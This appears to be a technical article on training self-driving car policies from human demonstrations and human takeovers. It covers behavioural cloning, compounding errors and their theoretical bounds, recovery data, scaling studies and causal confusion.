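# Human demonstration and human takeover as training signals for self-driving systems

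## What demonstration and takeover are, and what each one records

Human demonstration and human takeover are two ways for a person to supply training data to a self-driving system. In a demonstration, the person drives a whole stretch of road while the car records its sensor data and the person's steering and pedal use. A takeover is the moment when a person supervising the system takes control from it, usually because the driving has gone wrong or looks about to. The correction is the stretch the person then drives until control returns to the system. Disengagement is a wider term for any switch from system to human control, whoever starts it, though official counts can define the word more narrowly.

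Both kinds of data are used to train the policy, the learned function that turns what the car senses into a planned path or into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that runs on production cars in China. It has about 140 million parameters, takes in seven camera views and laser-scanner points, and puts out 32 candidate paths covering the next six seconds. The network scores the candidates and the car follows the top one. This cycle repeats ten times a second, so the car drives only the first part of each plan. Other designs also output control commands directly. The policy in *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) produces both a path and a set of commands, averages the two for steering and throttle, and uses whichever brakes harder.

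### Copying a driver, and checking the copy

Whoever supplies the correct driving is the expert. The plainest way to learn from an expert is behavioural cloning: training a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the expert's recorded actions. The training set is a long list of pairs, each holding an observation $o_t$ (what the sensors captured at time $t$) and an action $a_t$ (what the expert did then, or the path the expert went on to drive). Training adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ through its parameters $\theta$ to make this sum small:

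$$\sum_t \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_t),\, a_t\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the mismatch, for instance the distance in metres between the planned path and the driven one. If the policy steers round parked vehicles, it learned to do so from the people in the recordings, since nobody wrote a rule about them. Imitation of human or other expert driving is still the main source of supervision for such systems, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

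An open-loop test runs the trained policy on a recorded drive and compares its output with what the driver did. The policy's steering doesn't affect the next camera frame, which still comes from the driver's trip. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives on a road or in a simulator, and every command changes what the cameras capture next.

Open-loop tests need few resources and use real traffic, but their scores can mislead, partly because small errors compound once the policy does the driving. *LaWanle* (2026) gives another reason. The error measure in nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving, rewards a model for extrapolating the car's current motion, which on an empty street is nearly always what the human did too. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapted the driver-assistance software openpilot to closed-loop driving in scenes rebuilt from real logs, provides a clearer example. Longer training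 on recorded driving gave the lowest open-loop error in its family of variants, but it also added the most runs that scored zero through the policy's own fault. Its effect on the average score was within the noise.

Closed-loop tests have weaknesses too. A common compromise, also used in *DriveE2E* (2025), is to generate new views from wherever the policy has taken the car but replay the other vehicles' recorded movements, so those vehicles cannot react. In *Lao Siji*, the policy stopped on time but pulled away late, and a replayed car drove into the back of it. A closed-loop score therefore needs a note on how the other traffic behaved.

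### One parked van, two logs

A car is travelling at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h) on the right-hand side of a two-lane street. A van parked at the kerb 48 metres ahead sticks out into the lane. If the car stayed in the middle of its lane, it would clear the van by 30 centimetres, which is uncomfortably close. The table compares two twelve-second logs of this scene, using illustrative figures. "Clearance" is the sideways gap the car would leave when passing the van if it kept its current position in the lane. A negative value means a collision.

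| Time | Demonstration log | Takeover log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Human drives; clearance 0.3 m | System drives; clearance 0.3 m |
| 2 s | Human eases left; 0.5 m | System drifts right; 0.1 m |
| 4 s | Human is still moving left; 1.1 m | Van 16 m ahead; −0.3 m; human takes the wheel |
| 6 s | Human draws level with the van; 1.2 m | Human has braked and steered left; 0.5 m |
| 8 s | Human steers back towards lane centre | Human is almost past the van; 0.7 m |
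| 10 s | Human drives in lane centre | Human is back in lane centre and hands control back |
| 12 s | Human drives in lane centre | System drives in lane centre |

The demonstration log records a human action for every moment. A policy that copies these actions has a good example of what to do when a van is 48 metres away and the gap is tight, but none for when the van is 16 metres away and the two vehicles are on course to collide, because this driver never let the situation reach that point.

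The takeover log does contain that situation. It records four seconds of the system getting into it and six seconds of a human getting out. The system's four seconds are harder to use. The last seconds of system driving before a takeover are called the pre-takeover window, and the error usually lies there. At second 3, the log contains the wrong steering command but not what the human would have done instead. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in its own data, where there is no expert action to copy until the expert steps in.

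The log also doesn't record when the error began, only when the human took over. It is unclear, for example, whether the drift was already a mistake at second 2, when the car would still have scraped past. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) assume that the supervisor regards some driving as good enough, leaves it alone, and steps in as soon as the car departs from it. Under that assumption, a single log yields three kinds of data: driving the human accepted, a short run of bad driving just before the takeover, and the human's own actions. With a one-tenth-scale car, they counted the last 15 steps before each takeover, about 3 metres of travel, as the bad driving. They chose that figure to match how far ahead the car's controller planned, so it does not carry over to a van on a street.

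| | Demonstration | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the situations? | The human, by driving into them | The system until the takeover, then the human, starting from wherever the system had put the car |
| Who chose the actions? | The human | The system, then the human, then the system again |
| Human driving in the 12 s | 12 s | 6 s |
| Does the log show an error? | No | Yes, though only the takeover marks it; the start and the cause are open |

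The last row describes the van example and does not always hold, because people make mistakes in demonstrations and sometimes take over from a system that was doing fine.

Real takeover logs vary widely in how much they record. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) used a similar task, driving on a two-lane road with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres in one lane or the other. The human alone decided when to take over, by turning the steering wheel, and when to give control back, by pressing a button. For training, they added only the human's actions during corrections, and they separately recorded how uncertain the policy was at each takeover. Their training set would not have included the four seconds of drift in the van example.

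The production cars in Ren and colleagues' study record far more. Each takeover saves the sensor data, the model's plans and the human's driving from 30 seconds before it to 30 seconds after. Only the second half can contain human corrections. After filtering, the team had 11,162 of these 60-second segments, or about 186 hours. Most of the raw logs involve problems less serious than a near miss. Navigation problems, such as a missed right turn, account for 35.8% and lane changes for 33.5%. Obstacle avoidance, which includes the parked van example, makes up 22.3%.

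### Who takes over

A paid safety driver can work to a set standard. Spencer and colleagues set one on a small scale by telling their human supervisor to intervene as consistently as possible, based on collisions and jerky steering. In Kelly and colleagues' trials with a full-size car, a safety driver monitored the vehicle while a second person, who could see the simulated obstacles, corrected it with an auxiliary wheel and pedals.

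Car owners have no such instructions. They take the wheel when the car is about to hit something, but also when they prefer the other lane or remember an errand. Ren and colleagues, whose supervisors were "drivers or safety testers", say that people intervene too late or unnecessarily.

In a simulator, a late takeover harms no one, and the researcher picks the scenes. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CoReVLA*, first let their policy run a scene alone. If it got stuck or crashed, they replayed the scene with a safety driver in a virtual-reality headset, who took over when danger arose. Their records include where the driver was looking at that moment, which an ordinary car log may well lack. But the policy had already failed once in every scene in the set, so the data can't be used to estimate how often a person would have stepped in on an ordinary drive.

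Much of the published research uses a program instead of a person. Gao and colleagues note that takeover experts are typically human, but they use a program for consistency, optimality and scale. Liu and colleagues also use a program, and cite the lack of open takeover data. Both teams use PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver for the CARLA simulator that reads the exact position and speed of everything around it directly from the simulator's memory.

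The gate, meaning the rule or person that decides when control passes, is then a few lines of code. In Liu and colleagues' set-up PDM-Lite takes over when it detects a coming collision, or when its steering differs from the policy's by more than a fixed threshold, and it drives for exactly two seconds. Gao and colleagues use three triggers:

- the policy fails for half a second to slow down behind another vehicle when the program would;
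- a collision is less than a second away at current speeds;
- the car is stuck in dense traffic after missing its chance to change lanes.

Their program then drives for two and a half seconds. In the parked van example, the collision trigger would fire at about second 5, with 8 metres left, a second later than the human takes over in the table. The program would hand back control at second 7.5, whether or not the car had passed the van.

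This affects how to interpret results, first because of timing. A program applies the same rule every time it takes over. Spencer and colleagues tested an inconsistent expert in a simulated racing game, using a trained network that scored similar-looking situations very differently. The methods that learn from interventions were efficient at first but then stopped improving. They consider this a good indication of how a novice human supervisor might affect training, which is plausible, though they did not test novices. Gains measured with PDM-Lite come from timely, consistent takeovers, which a fleet of car owners will not supply.

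The expert also has information that the learning policy lacks. Suppose a pedestrian is standing behind the parked van. PDM-Lite has the pedestrian's coordinates and can brake, but the policy's cameras capture only the van, so the policy has to learn from a log that pairs an ordinary street with sudden braking. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, measured how much this mismatch harms the policy's driving. They altered PDM-Lite to ignore whatever the policy's sensors could not pick up, and to drive more cautiously where those sensors would leave doubt. Then they collected the same amount of data as before and trained the same model on it.

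The resulting policy's driving score (the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction) rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on a test with routes about 2 kilometres long. On Bench2Drive, whose routes are about 150 metres long, it rose from 83.6 to 84.9. The demonstrating program itself drove no better than before, so the gain came from demonstrations that were easier to copy.

Those were demonstrations, but the unaltered PDM-Lite supplies the corrections in both takeover studies, so those corrections presumably reflect the same hidden knowledge. Human experts also have information that the policy lacks, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, but they cannot see what is behind a van.

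A program's timely takeovers make its data easier to learn from, but its hidden knowledge makes this harder. So no fixed discount can convert a result obtained with a program into a forecast for human supervisors. Readers have to check who or what the expert was, what triggered the takeover and how long it lasted.

Developers currently train a policy on demonstrations first and use takeover data in post-training, the further training of that policy. Gao and colleagues started with about 3.1 million frames of demonstration before collecting any takeovers, and Ren and colleagues started with a model already on the road. Takeovers are only one possible training signal for post-training. Much of the work in this field uses rules to score a policy's plans on recorded driving, with no supervisor involved. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the field as still at an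 early stage.

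## Collecting demonstrations and training on them

Post-training requires a policy that can already drive, which developers get by training on recordings of human drivers. They make most of the decisions before training starts: who drives, where, what to record, what to discard and how often to show the policy rare cases.

The instructions to drivers can be short. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained DAVE-2, an NVIDIA network that steered a car from camera images. They asked drivers to stay fully attentive but otherwise drive as usual. Waymo, the robotaxi company, was more selective about whose driving it used. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used only demonstrations by Waymo's safety drivers and excluded every mile driven wholly or partly by the automation.

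Routes matter because behavioural cloning has no examples to copy in situations the drivers never met. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) calls this coverage the method's basic limit. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 8,000 hours of NVIDIA's driving data from over ten countries. About 52% was urban and 36% motorway, while 84% was in daylight and 5% on snow or ice. They kept the training and test sets close to this mix, and assigned whole regions to one set or the other so that a policy could not score well at a junction by having memorised it.

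Developers record the driver's actions in different forms. DAVE-2's data car stored the steering as $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres. On a straight road the radius is infinite, which a network can't output, but $1/r$ is zero. Naumann and colleagues instead paired the images with the path the driver took over the next three seconds, stored as 15 points.

Which data to discard depends on the task. Bojarski and colleagues wanted only lane following, so they removed lane changes and turns. They kept ten frames a second because more would have been nearly identical. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), an earlier Waymo project, removed long stationary stretches and all highway driving, the latter because its model's input covered only 64 metres ahead. Baniodeh and colleagues cut nearly six million drives into 30-second segments and removed duplicates. Each training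 example uses five seconds as input and the following eleven as the target, with a new example starting every 1.5 seconds. This turned 59.8 million segments into 541 million examples, though neighbouring examples share most of their content.

Even after filtering, most of the data is ordinary driving. Naumann and colleagues' data is 91.8% lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes, so 8,192 hours contain only about 250 hours of lane changes. Bojarski and colleagues countered a bias towards driving straight by adding a higher proportion of frames from curves. The problem persists in current models. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a behaviour-cloned policy keeps going straight behind a slowing car and hits it. The paper attributes this to the moments before a stop being too rare in the training data.

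### The behavioural cloning loss

With a route instruction and a weight for each example added, the sum that training tries to make small becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i,c_i),\,a_i\big)$$

As before, $o_i$ is the observation, $a_i$ is the driver's action or path, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the mismatch between the policy's output and $a_i$. The other symbols are new:

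- $N$ is the number of training examples, and $i$ picks out one of them.
- $c_i$ is the route instruction, such as "turn right in 40 metres". Without it, the policy couldn't know which way the driver meant to go at a junction.
- $w_i$ is the weight of the example. Setting it to 3 for lane changes has about the same effect as including each one three times.

Each training step computes the loss on a batch of examples and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces that loss. Baniodeh and colleagues used batches of 512.

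The choice of $\ell$ affects how the car behaves when there is more than one good option. DAVE-2 used the squared difference between the network's steering and the driver's. Suppose a box is lying in the middle of a wide lane, and half the drivers pass 1.5 metres to its left and half 1.5 metres to its right. The single prediction with the smallest average squared error is an offset of zero, which takes the car straight into the box. Baniodeh and colleagues avoid this averaging by dividing movement into a fixed set of small steps and training the model to give each step a probability. The loss is then the cross-entropy, $\ell=-\log p_\theta(a_i\mid o_i,c_i)$, which is small when the model gave a high probability to the step the driver took. The model can then give left and right about 50% each and the centre almost nothing.

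### What the policy learns from the driver, and what it doesn't

Systems trained on demonstrations can learn things that no one specified. In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau trained a small network to steer a van. The network developed detectors for the whole road when the training roads were all equally wide, and for a single edge when the widths varied. DAVE-2 likewise learned to detect the outline of the road, although it was trained only to match a steering value. Recorded paths also capture driving style, such as how early a driver pulls out for a van and how large a gap they want before merging, whether or not the driver could put it into words.

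Policies can also combine what they have learned. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, sorted driving from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto into 23 scenario types and withheld two from training: steering round an obstacle on a highway, and waiting to turn. With 50,000 training demonstrations, their model did worse on both than on similar types it had trained on. With more data the gap narrowed quickly, and the model came to do better on the highway type than on types it had trained on. Its training data had included fast driving and slow manoeuvres round obstacles, but only separately. These were open-loop results, though.

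The loss contains no information about why the driver did something or what would have happened otherwise. In the parked van example, the human passed with 1.2 metres of clearance. A plan that passes 1.3 metres further left has the same error as one that passes 1.3 metres further right, but the second hits the van. The log also doesn't show whether the driver needed the full 1.2 metres or would have accepted 1 metre. The policy may tie the action to something that merely accompanied it, an error called causal confusion. Bansal and colleagues had no collisions in their demonstrations, so the idea of avoiding them was only implicit, and they did not expect it to generalise well.

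### Recovery examples without a human error

A careful driver rarely shows how to recover from a bad position, which the policy needs to know once its own small errors take it off the recorded paths (covariate shift). If the driver occasionally swerves on purpose to demonstrate steering back, the log also records the swerves, and behavioural cloning copies them along with the recoveries.

Suppose that in one out of every 20 moments when the car is centred on a straight road, the driver begins a deliberate swerve to the right, and the camera image looks the same in all 20. A policy trained with squared error will learn to steer right constantly, at a twentieth of the swerve's strength. A policy that samples actions from its learned probabilities will instead begin a swerve in one out of 20 of these centred moments. If the driver swerved equally often to both sides, the constant pull would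 cancel out, but the sampling policy would still swerve. The developer could cut the outward half of each swerve from the log, but someone would have to mark where that half ends, and the driver would still have to swerve on a real road.

Engineers therefore looked for ways to train on the recovery alone. Pomerleau trained the first ALVINN without any human driving, using 1,200 simulated pictures of roads seen from various positions and angles. Each was labelled with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The network then drove the van 400 metres along a wooded path at half a metre per second.

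Making the simulated pictures took about six hours of computing, and a network trained on gentle simulated bends did badly on sharp real ones. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau switched to training the network on a human driver in real time. Software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering label for each shift. Each frame gave 15 examples, 14 of which showed the van out of position but not how it got there. To stop a long straight from erasing what the network had learned about curves, he trained it on a store of 200 examples and mostly replaced those it already handled best. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for as much as half a mile.

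DAVE-2 replaced some of the software shifts with real cameras. The car had a camera on each side as well as one in the centre, so normal driving also produced two off-centre views. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account of the project, describes an early rig with three GoPro cameras held on by suction cups. Bojarski and colleagues labelled each off-centre image with steering that would return the car to the right position and direction within two seconds. For example, a car going 8 metres per second on a straight road covers 16 metres in that time. To return from half a metre too far right, it could follow an arc to the left and then an equal arc to the right, each with a radius of 128 metres. The label, which is the inverse of the turning radius, would then change from 0 to 1/128 to the left.

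For other positions and angles, the DAVE-2 team warped the nearest camera's image as if everything below the horizon were flat ground. This distorts anything that stands up from the road, such as a parked van, but they found it harmless for lane following. Trained on about 72 hours of recorded driving, DAVE-2 steered for roughly 98% of a typical local trip, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads, and covered 10 miles of a divided highway without human intervention.

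Bansal and colleagues had data from about 60 days of continuous driving. Their model worked from a top-down drawing of the road, with other vehicles as boxes, so they could move the car and redraw the picture without distortion. To create synthetic examples of the car recovering, they took a recorded path, kept its two ends, moved the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees there, and fitted a smooth path through the result. They gave these examples only a tenth of the normal weight, to avoid teaching the model to make the deviations itself.

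They allowed the altered paths to hit other cars or leave the road, and added terms to the loss that penalised both. On half the examples, chosen at random, they switched off imitation and trained on these other terms alone. They then tested several versions of the model in simulation, 20 variations per situation:

| Training | Recovering from a bad position | Passing a parked car |
|---|---|---|
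| Imitation only | Never | Hits it about half the time; sometimes gets stuck |
| Plus altered paths | Half the time | Hits it about half the time |
| Plus penalties, and imitation off for half the examples | Always | Hits it 10% of the time |

Recovery examples alone taught the model to correct a drift, but it also needed the explicit penalties to pass the parked car. The full version also drove a real car through turns and stop signs, although Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional motion planning. On recorded human driving, it had a higher open-loop error than the imitation-only version, even though it drove far better.

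Simulators now supply some of the unusual positions. *DriveZero* (2026), which aims to train driving models beyond human demonstrations, added simulated scenes from outside the usual range to its training data. Its combined score on a two-stage benchmark rose by 5.6 points to 57.1. The score for the second stage, which starts the car from displaced positions, rose by 8.3 points, but the score for the easier first stage fell by 1.8, apparently because of the practice at recovering.

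### What more hours of driving buy

Three studies have measured how performance changes with the amount of demonstration data. Two of them found that open-loop gains did not carry over fully to closed-loop driving.

| Study | Human driving | Open-loop error | Closed-loop driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 2024 | About 30,000 hours | Falls steadily | Navigation and efficiency keep improving; safety and comfort gains slow down |
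| Naumann and colleagues, 2025 | 16 to 8,192 hours | Falls, ever more slowly | No improvement after 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues, 2025 | 447,000 hours | Falls as model and data grow | Fewer failures as model and data grow |

In Zheng and colleagues' fit, open-loop error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188, so each doubling cuts the error by about 12%. Naumann and colleagues needed a curve with a floor:

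$$E(h)=0.543+1.358\,h^{-0.396}$$

Here $h$ is hours of training data and $E$ is the error at the end of the three-second path, relative to the error after 16 hours. At 8,192 hours the curve gives 0.58, close to the floor of 0.543. A further 1% improvement would take an estimated 4,000 more hours, and a 5% improvement about 273,000. These estimates may be too low, because an earlier fit predicted that 4,793 hours would reach an error that actually took 8,192. The floor doesn't depend on the driving data alone, since a larger network reached the smaller one's best result with only about 3,000 hours.

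Their closed-loop test was narrow. It used two simulated highway scenarios with little traffic and measured how far the car drove before leaving the drivable area. That distance levelled off at around one kilometre, and neither enlarging the planning module nor making the training images look more like the simulator's helped.

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo got a more encouraging result. They trained 84 models of up to 118 million parameters and found the best split between model size and data for each computing budget. With ten times the computing, the best split used a model about 4.3 times larger and about 2.8 times as many examples. When models from this series drove in 30-second simulations, where some of the other vehicles could react, the number of failed runs fell as the computing budget rose.

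This contradicts the NVIDIA plateau less directly than it might seem. Waymo's models received the positions of surrounding objects from a perception system, while NVIDIA's had to interpret simulated camera images after training on real ones. Waymo also enlarged the model together with the data, so its curve doesn't show how much an extra hour of driving helps on its own. A run counted as failed if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human had, so the score partly measures resemblance to the human. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons mixed different model designs, whereas theirs changed only scale. That is a fair reason to expect scale to improve closed-loop performance in a well-matched set-up, but a developer who has only added hours of driving still has to test whether performance improves.

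### What the hours cost

Waymo's 447,000 hours would take one driver more than 220 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Some of that experience can come from observing other road users. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of surrounding road users and found that ten observed miles were as useful as two to three demonstrated miles for predicting the human-driven Waymo car. Waymo's own vehicles recorded all the observations, so footage from elsewhere may be less useful.

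Storage needs grow with the number and resolution of the sensors. Zheng and colleagues' cars carried seven 3840-by-2160-pixel cameras and a laser scanner. At ten frames a second and three bytes per pixel, the cameras alone would produce about 6.3 terabytes an hour before compression. For training, the researchers shrank the images to about a seventeenth of the original pixel count. A developer who keeps only the smaller images saves a lot of space but can't later train a model that needs the lost detail.

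Much of this money is spent on uneventful driving that resembles what the developer already has, so it is worth looking for specific situations. Zheng and colleagues added more examples of two scenario types that their model handled badly, while holding the total amount of data constant. For joining a highway from a side road, increasing the number of demonstrations from 643 to 1,485 cut the open-loop error by 16.9%. At their average length of about 27 seconds, the 842 extra demonstrations total little more than six hours. Finding them may require searching through thousands of hours of recordings, but software can do most of the search, sorting recordings by map position and the movements of nearby vehicles.

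More data doesn't remove bad habits that many drivers share. Pomerleau regularly replaced some stored examples at random so that momentary steering mistakes would not accumulate, and a large dataset dilutes such mistakes in much the same way. But a common habit, such as following too closely, appears in the data as normal driving. Zheng and colleagues found that their policy's compliance with traffic rules improved only unevenly with more data, which they attribute partly to the loss having no term for rules. A test that scores how closely a policy resembles a human driver won't expose these habits.

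Human driving can also be improved on by some measures. On a benchmark that simulates four seconds at a time, the human drivers in the recordings scored 94.8 out of 100. A planner in *DriveZero*, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward), scored 95.8. The planner had exact information about its surroundings, which no car on the road has, but a perfect copy of the human drivers would still have scored one point lower.

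## Finding out what demonstrations alone leave untaught

A policy trained on demonstrations can match human drivers closely on every recorded drive and still get into trouble a minute after it starts driving on its own. One reason is covariate shift, the mismatch between the situations in its training data and those its own driving leads to. A developer has to find out how much this mismatch worsens the policy's driving before deciding what data to collect next.

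### How small errors compound

In the parked van example, suppose the policy steers slightly further right than the human did. In an open-loop test, this only adds a few centimetres of error. When the policy is driving, the next camera frame shows the street from a little further right. The training set has fewer examples from there, so the next command is likely to be slightly worse, and it moves the car further right again. After a few seconds, the car is heading for the van from a position no recorded driver was ever in.

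Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage that grows with the square of the length of the drive. Let $\epsilon$ be the policy's chance of acting differently from the expert at any one step, measured in the situations the expert meets, and let $T$ be the number of steps. Then, over a whole drive,

$$\text{extra bad steps}\;\le\;\epsilon\,T^2$$

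The policy has $T$ opportunities to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil at most all $T$ steps.

A car that acts ten times a second takes 600 steps in a minute. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving familiar situations at each step, and every step after it leaves is bad. If it leaves, it does so halfway through on average, so the expected number of bad steps is about half of 0.0001 × 600², or 18. If the car can return to familiar situations within 30 steps, or three seconds, the expected number falls to 600 × 0.0001 × 30, or 1.8. Over two minutes, the figures are about 72 without recovery and 3.6 with it.

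These averages don't show how unevenly the bad steps are spread across drives. Without recovery, about 94% of one-minute drives have no bad steps, and the other 6% have around 300 each. Someone who watches only five drives will probably see no bad steps.

The example is simplified. The chance of leaving is the same at every step, whereas a real policy may fail at one junction every time and almost never on an empty straight. Every situation is either familiar or unfamiliar. All bad steps count the same, although drifting 40 centimetres on an empty road is harmless and hitting a van ends the drive. The approximation $\epsilon T^2/2$ also works only while a departure is unlikely. For a ten-minute drive it gives 1,800 bad steps, but the exact figure is about 1,490.

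### Newer theory on how fast errors grow

Later work has shown that errors can grow more slowly than this, or much faster, depending on the expert and the type of action. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, accept that the older bound is tight, since Ross and Bagnell found a toy problem with only three states that reaches it. But they proved that behavioural cloning can do better under these conditions:

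- training minimises the cross-entropy loss;
- the policy uses the same parameters at every step;
- the expert always does the same thing in the same situation;
- some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the expert exactly.

The shortfall against the expert is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded drives, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from, and $R$ is the most a drive can score. If each step is worth up to one point, $R$ equals $T$, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the drive rather than the square of that length.

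The proof is based on whole drives. The policy and the expert drive identically until they first choose different actions, so the chance that they ever differ is the same whichever of them is driving. Training reduces that chance at a rate that depends on the number of drives in the data, not on their length. In the 600-step example, doubling the length of both the recordings and the test drive would leave the chance that they differ at about 6%. The expected number of bad steps would rise from 18 to 36, not to 72.

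Foster and colleagues then trained networks to imitate other networks. Longer tasks made no clear difference with a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, and only a small difference in a car game with obstacles. The imitator always had the same architecture as its expert, so an exact copy was possible.

Their work also weakens one common argument for takeovers. Earlier theory favoured consulting the expert while the policy drives, as DAgger does, because the policy learns to correct its mistakes. The benefit depends on recoverability, the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert drives from then on (about 30 steps in the example). Under the conditions above, Foster and colleagues proved that no such method can beat plain cloning in every case. They still expect it to help in practice, and constructed a case where it does. In that case, the expert's first action is very hard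 to learn, but correcting a wrong first action is easy. Cloning has to learn the first action, whereas a policy that can consult the expert only needs to learn the correction.

Imitation is harder when actions are continuous. The policy that Liu and colleagues trained has a control branch that picks one of nine steering values, so it can match the expert exactly. A policy that can output any steering angle will almost always be slightly off, even if only by a thousandth of a degree. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that such tiny errors can grow exponentially. In the problems the paper constructs, a policy's error when it acts for $T$ steps is at least its error on the expert's data times a constant times $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling. After 60 steps, the growth factor is about 19. The 1.05 comes from the paper's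 construction and is not a property of cars.

The construction uses two systems, and a correction that steadies one makes the other swing further and further. The expert never strays in the direction in which the systems differ, so the recordings look the same for both. As a loose analogy, recordings of a driver who is always perfectly centred don't show how sharply the car responds to a correction from off-centre. The result covers smooth policies that are deterministic or add the same random noise everywhere, however they learn from the recordings.

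In a simulation of one such system, as training went on, ordinary cloning steadily improved on held-out expert data but got steadily worse when it acted. Policies that carried out several planned actions before taking a new observation did better. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path.

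Driving meets only some of Foster and colleagues' conditions. The same network drives at every step, and Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo trained with cross-entropy. But different people do different things in the same situation, as with the box in the middle of the lane, and when experts vary like this, the number of recorded drives needed can again grow with the square of the drives' length. Human drivers also notice things that the sensors miss, so no setting of the network's parameters will copy them exactly.

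Simchowitz and colleagues' assumptions partly fit driving, since steering is continuous and careful drivers leave little data away from the usual path. However, their result requires that the system's response to the learner's actions be unknown. Carmakers know how a car responds to steering, and many policies output a path for a conventional controller to follow. How other drivers will respond is much harder to know. Exponential growth therefore seems unlikely in lane keeping and more plausible in a tight merge, although neither paper tested this on a road. Carrying out several actions before looking again also delays a car's reactions in traffic. At 8 metres per second, a car that commits to eight steps at ten steps a second travels 6.4 metres before it can react. None of these bounds predicts how quickly a particular policy's errors will grow, so the developer has to measure it.

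### Causal confusion and the car that stays stopped

A policy can also fail because it has learned the wrong reason for the driver's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a camera that can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light and the braking nearly always appear together in the recordings, so a policy that brakes only when the light is on has a low training error, but on the road it never starts braking. If the developer covers the dashboard, the policy has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives better. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as the hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

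De Haan and colleagues tested the idea behind the dashboard thought experiment on five simple control tasks and video games. For each task, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations but also showed one of them the expert's previous action, for instance as a number in the corner of the screen. All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network shown the previous action had lower error on held-out data but scored lower in play.

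As an example from driving, de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two policies with the same architecture learned from an expert whose driving the researchers deliberately disturbed. One of them also received its car's recent positions as input.

| | With its own recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
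| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information did better on recordings but drove worse. The collision counts varied a lot (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55), so they are weak evidence by themselves, but that policy also did worse on the other two driving measures. Bansal and colleagues had seen similar symptoms in ChauffeurNet and responded by randomly hiding the car's past motion during training.

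A common form of this failure is a car that stops and doesn't start again. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues confirmed causal confusion in realistic driving settings in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls the stopped-car version the inertia problem.

For example, a driver who waits 30 seconds at a red light produces 300 frames at ten frames a second. The right action is to stay still in 299 of them and to pull away in one. A policy that follows the rule "if my speed is zero, stay still" is therefore right 99.7% of the time on this recording, but when it drives, it stops at its first red light and never moves again. The rule is also easy to learn because speed is a single clean number, while the traffic light is a few pixels in a large image. Even if the wait is cut to its last two seconds,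 the rule is right in 19 of 20 frames, so the policy may still learn it.

These experiments are several years old, and current policies are far larger. Some of the symptoms persist, such as the late start in *Lao Siji* and the failure to slow down behind another car in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. But a late start can also come from caution or slow perception, and a failure to slow down can result from too few examples, so neither result shows that the policy had learned a false cause. Researchers are still working on remedies. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses records of where the expert looked to steer training towards the right cues.

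### Diagnosing a trained policy

The order of the tests matters because each one rules out a simpler explanation before the next, more expensive one.

**The developer first compares open-loop error** on the training recordings with that on recordings from regions the policy has never seen. If both are high, the network is too small or the training is at fault. If only the second is high, the policy has memorised its data or needs more of it. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto apply the same checks to Ross and Bagnell's experiments. Even a linear policy could work well, and the error on held-out data was close to the training error, so neither underfitting nor overfitting explained the failures.

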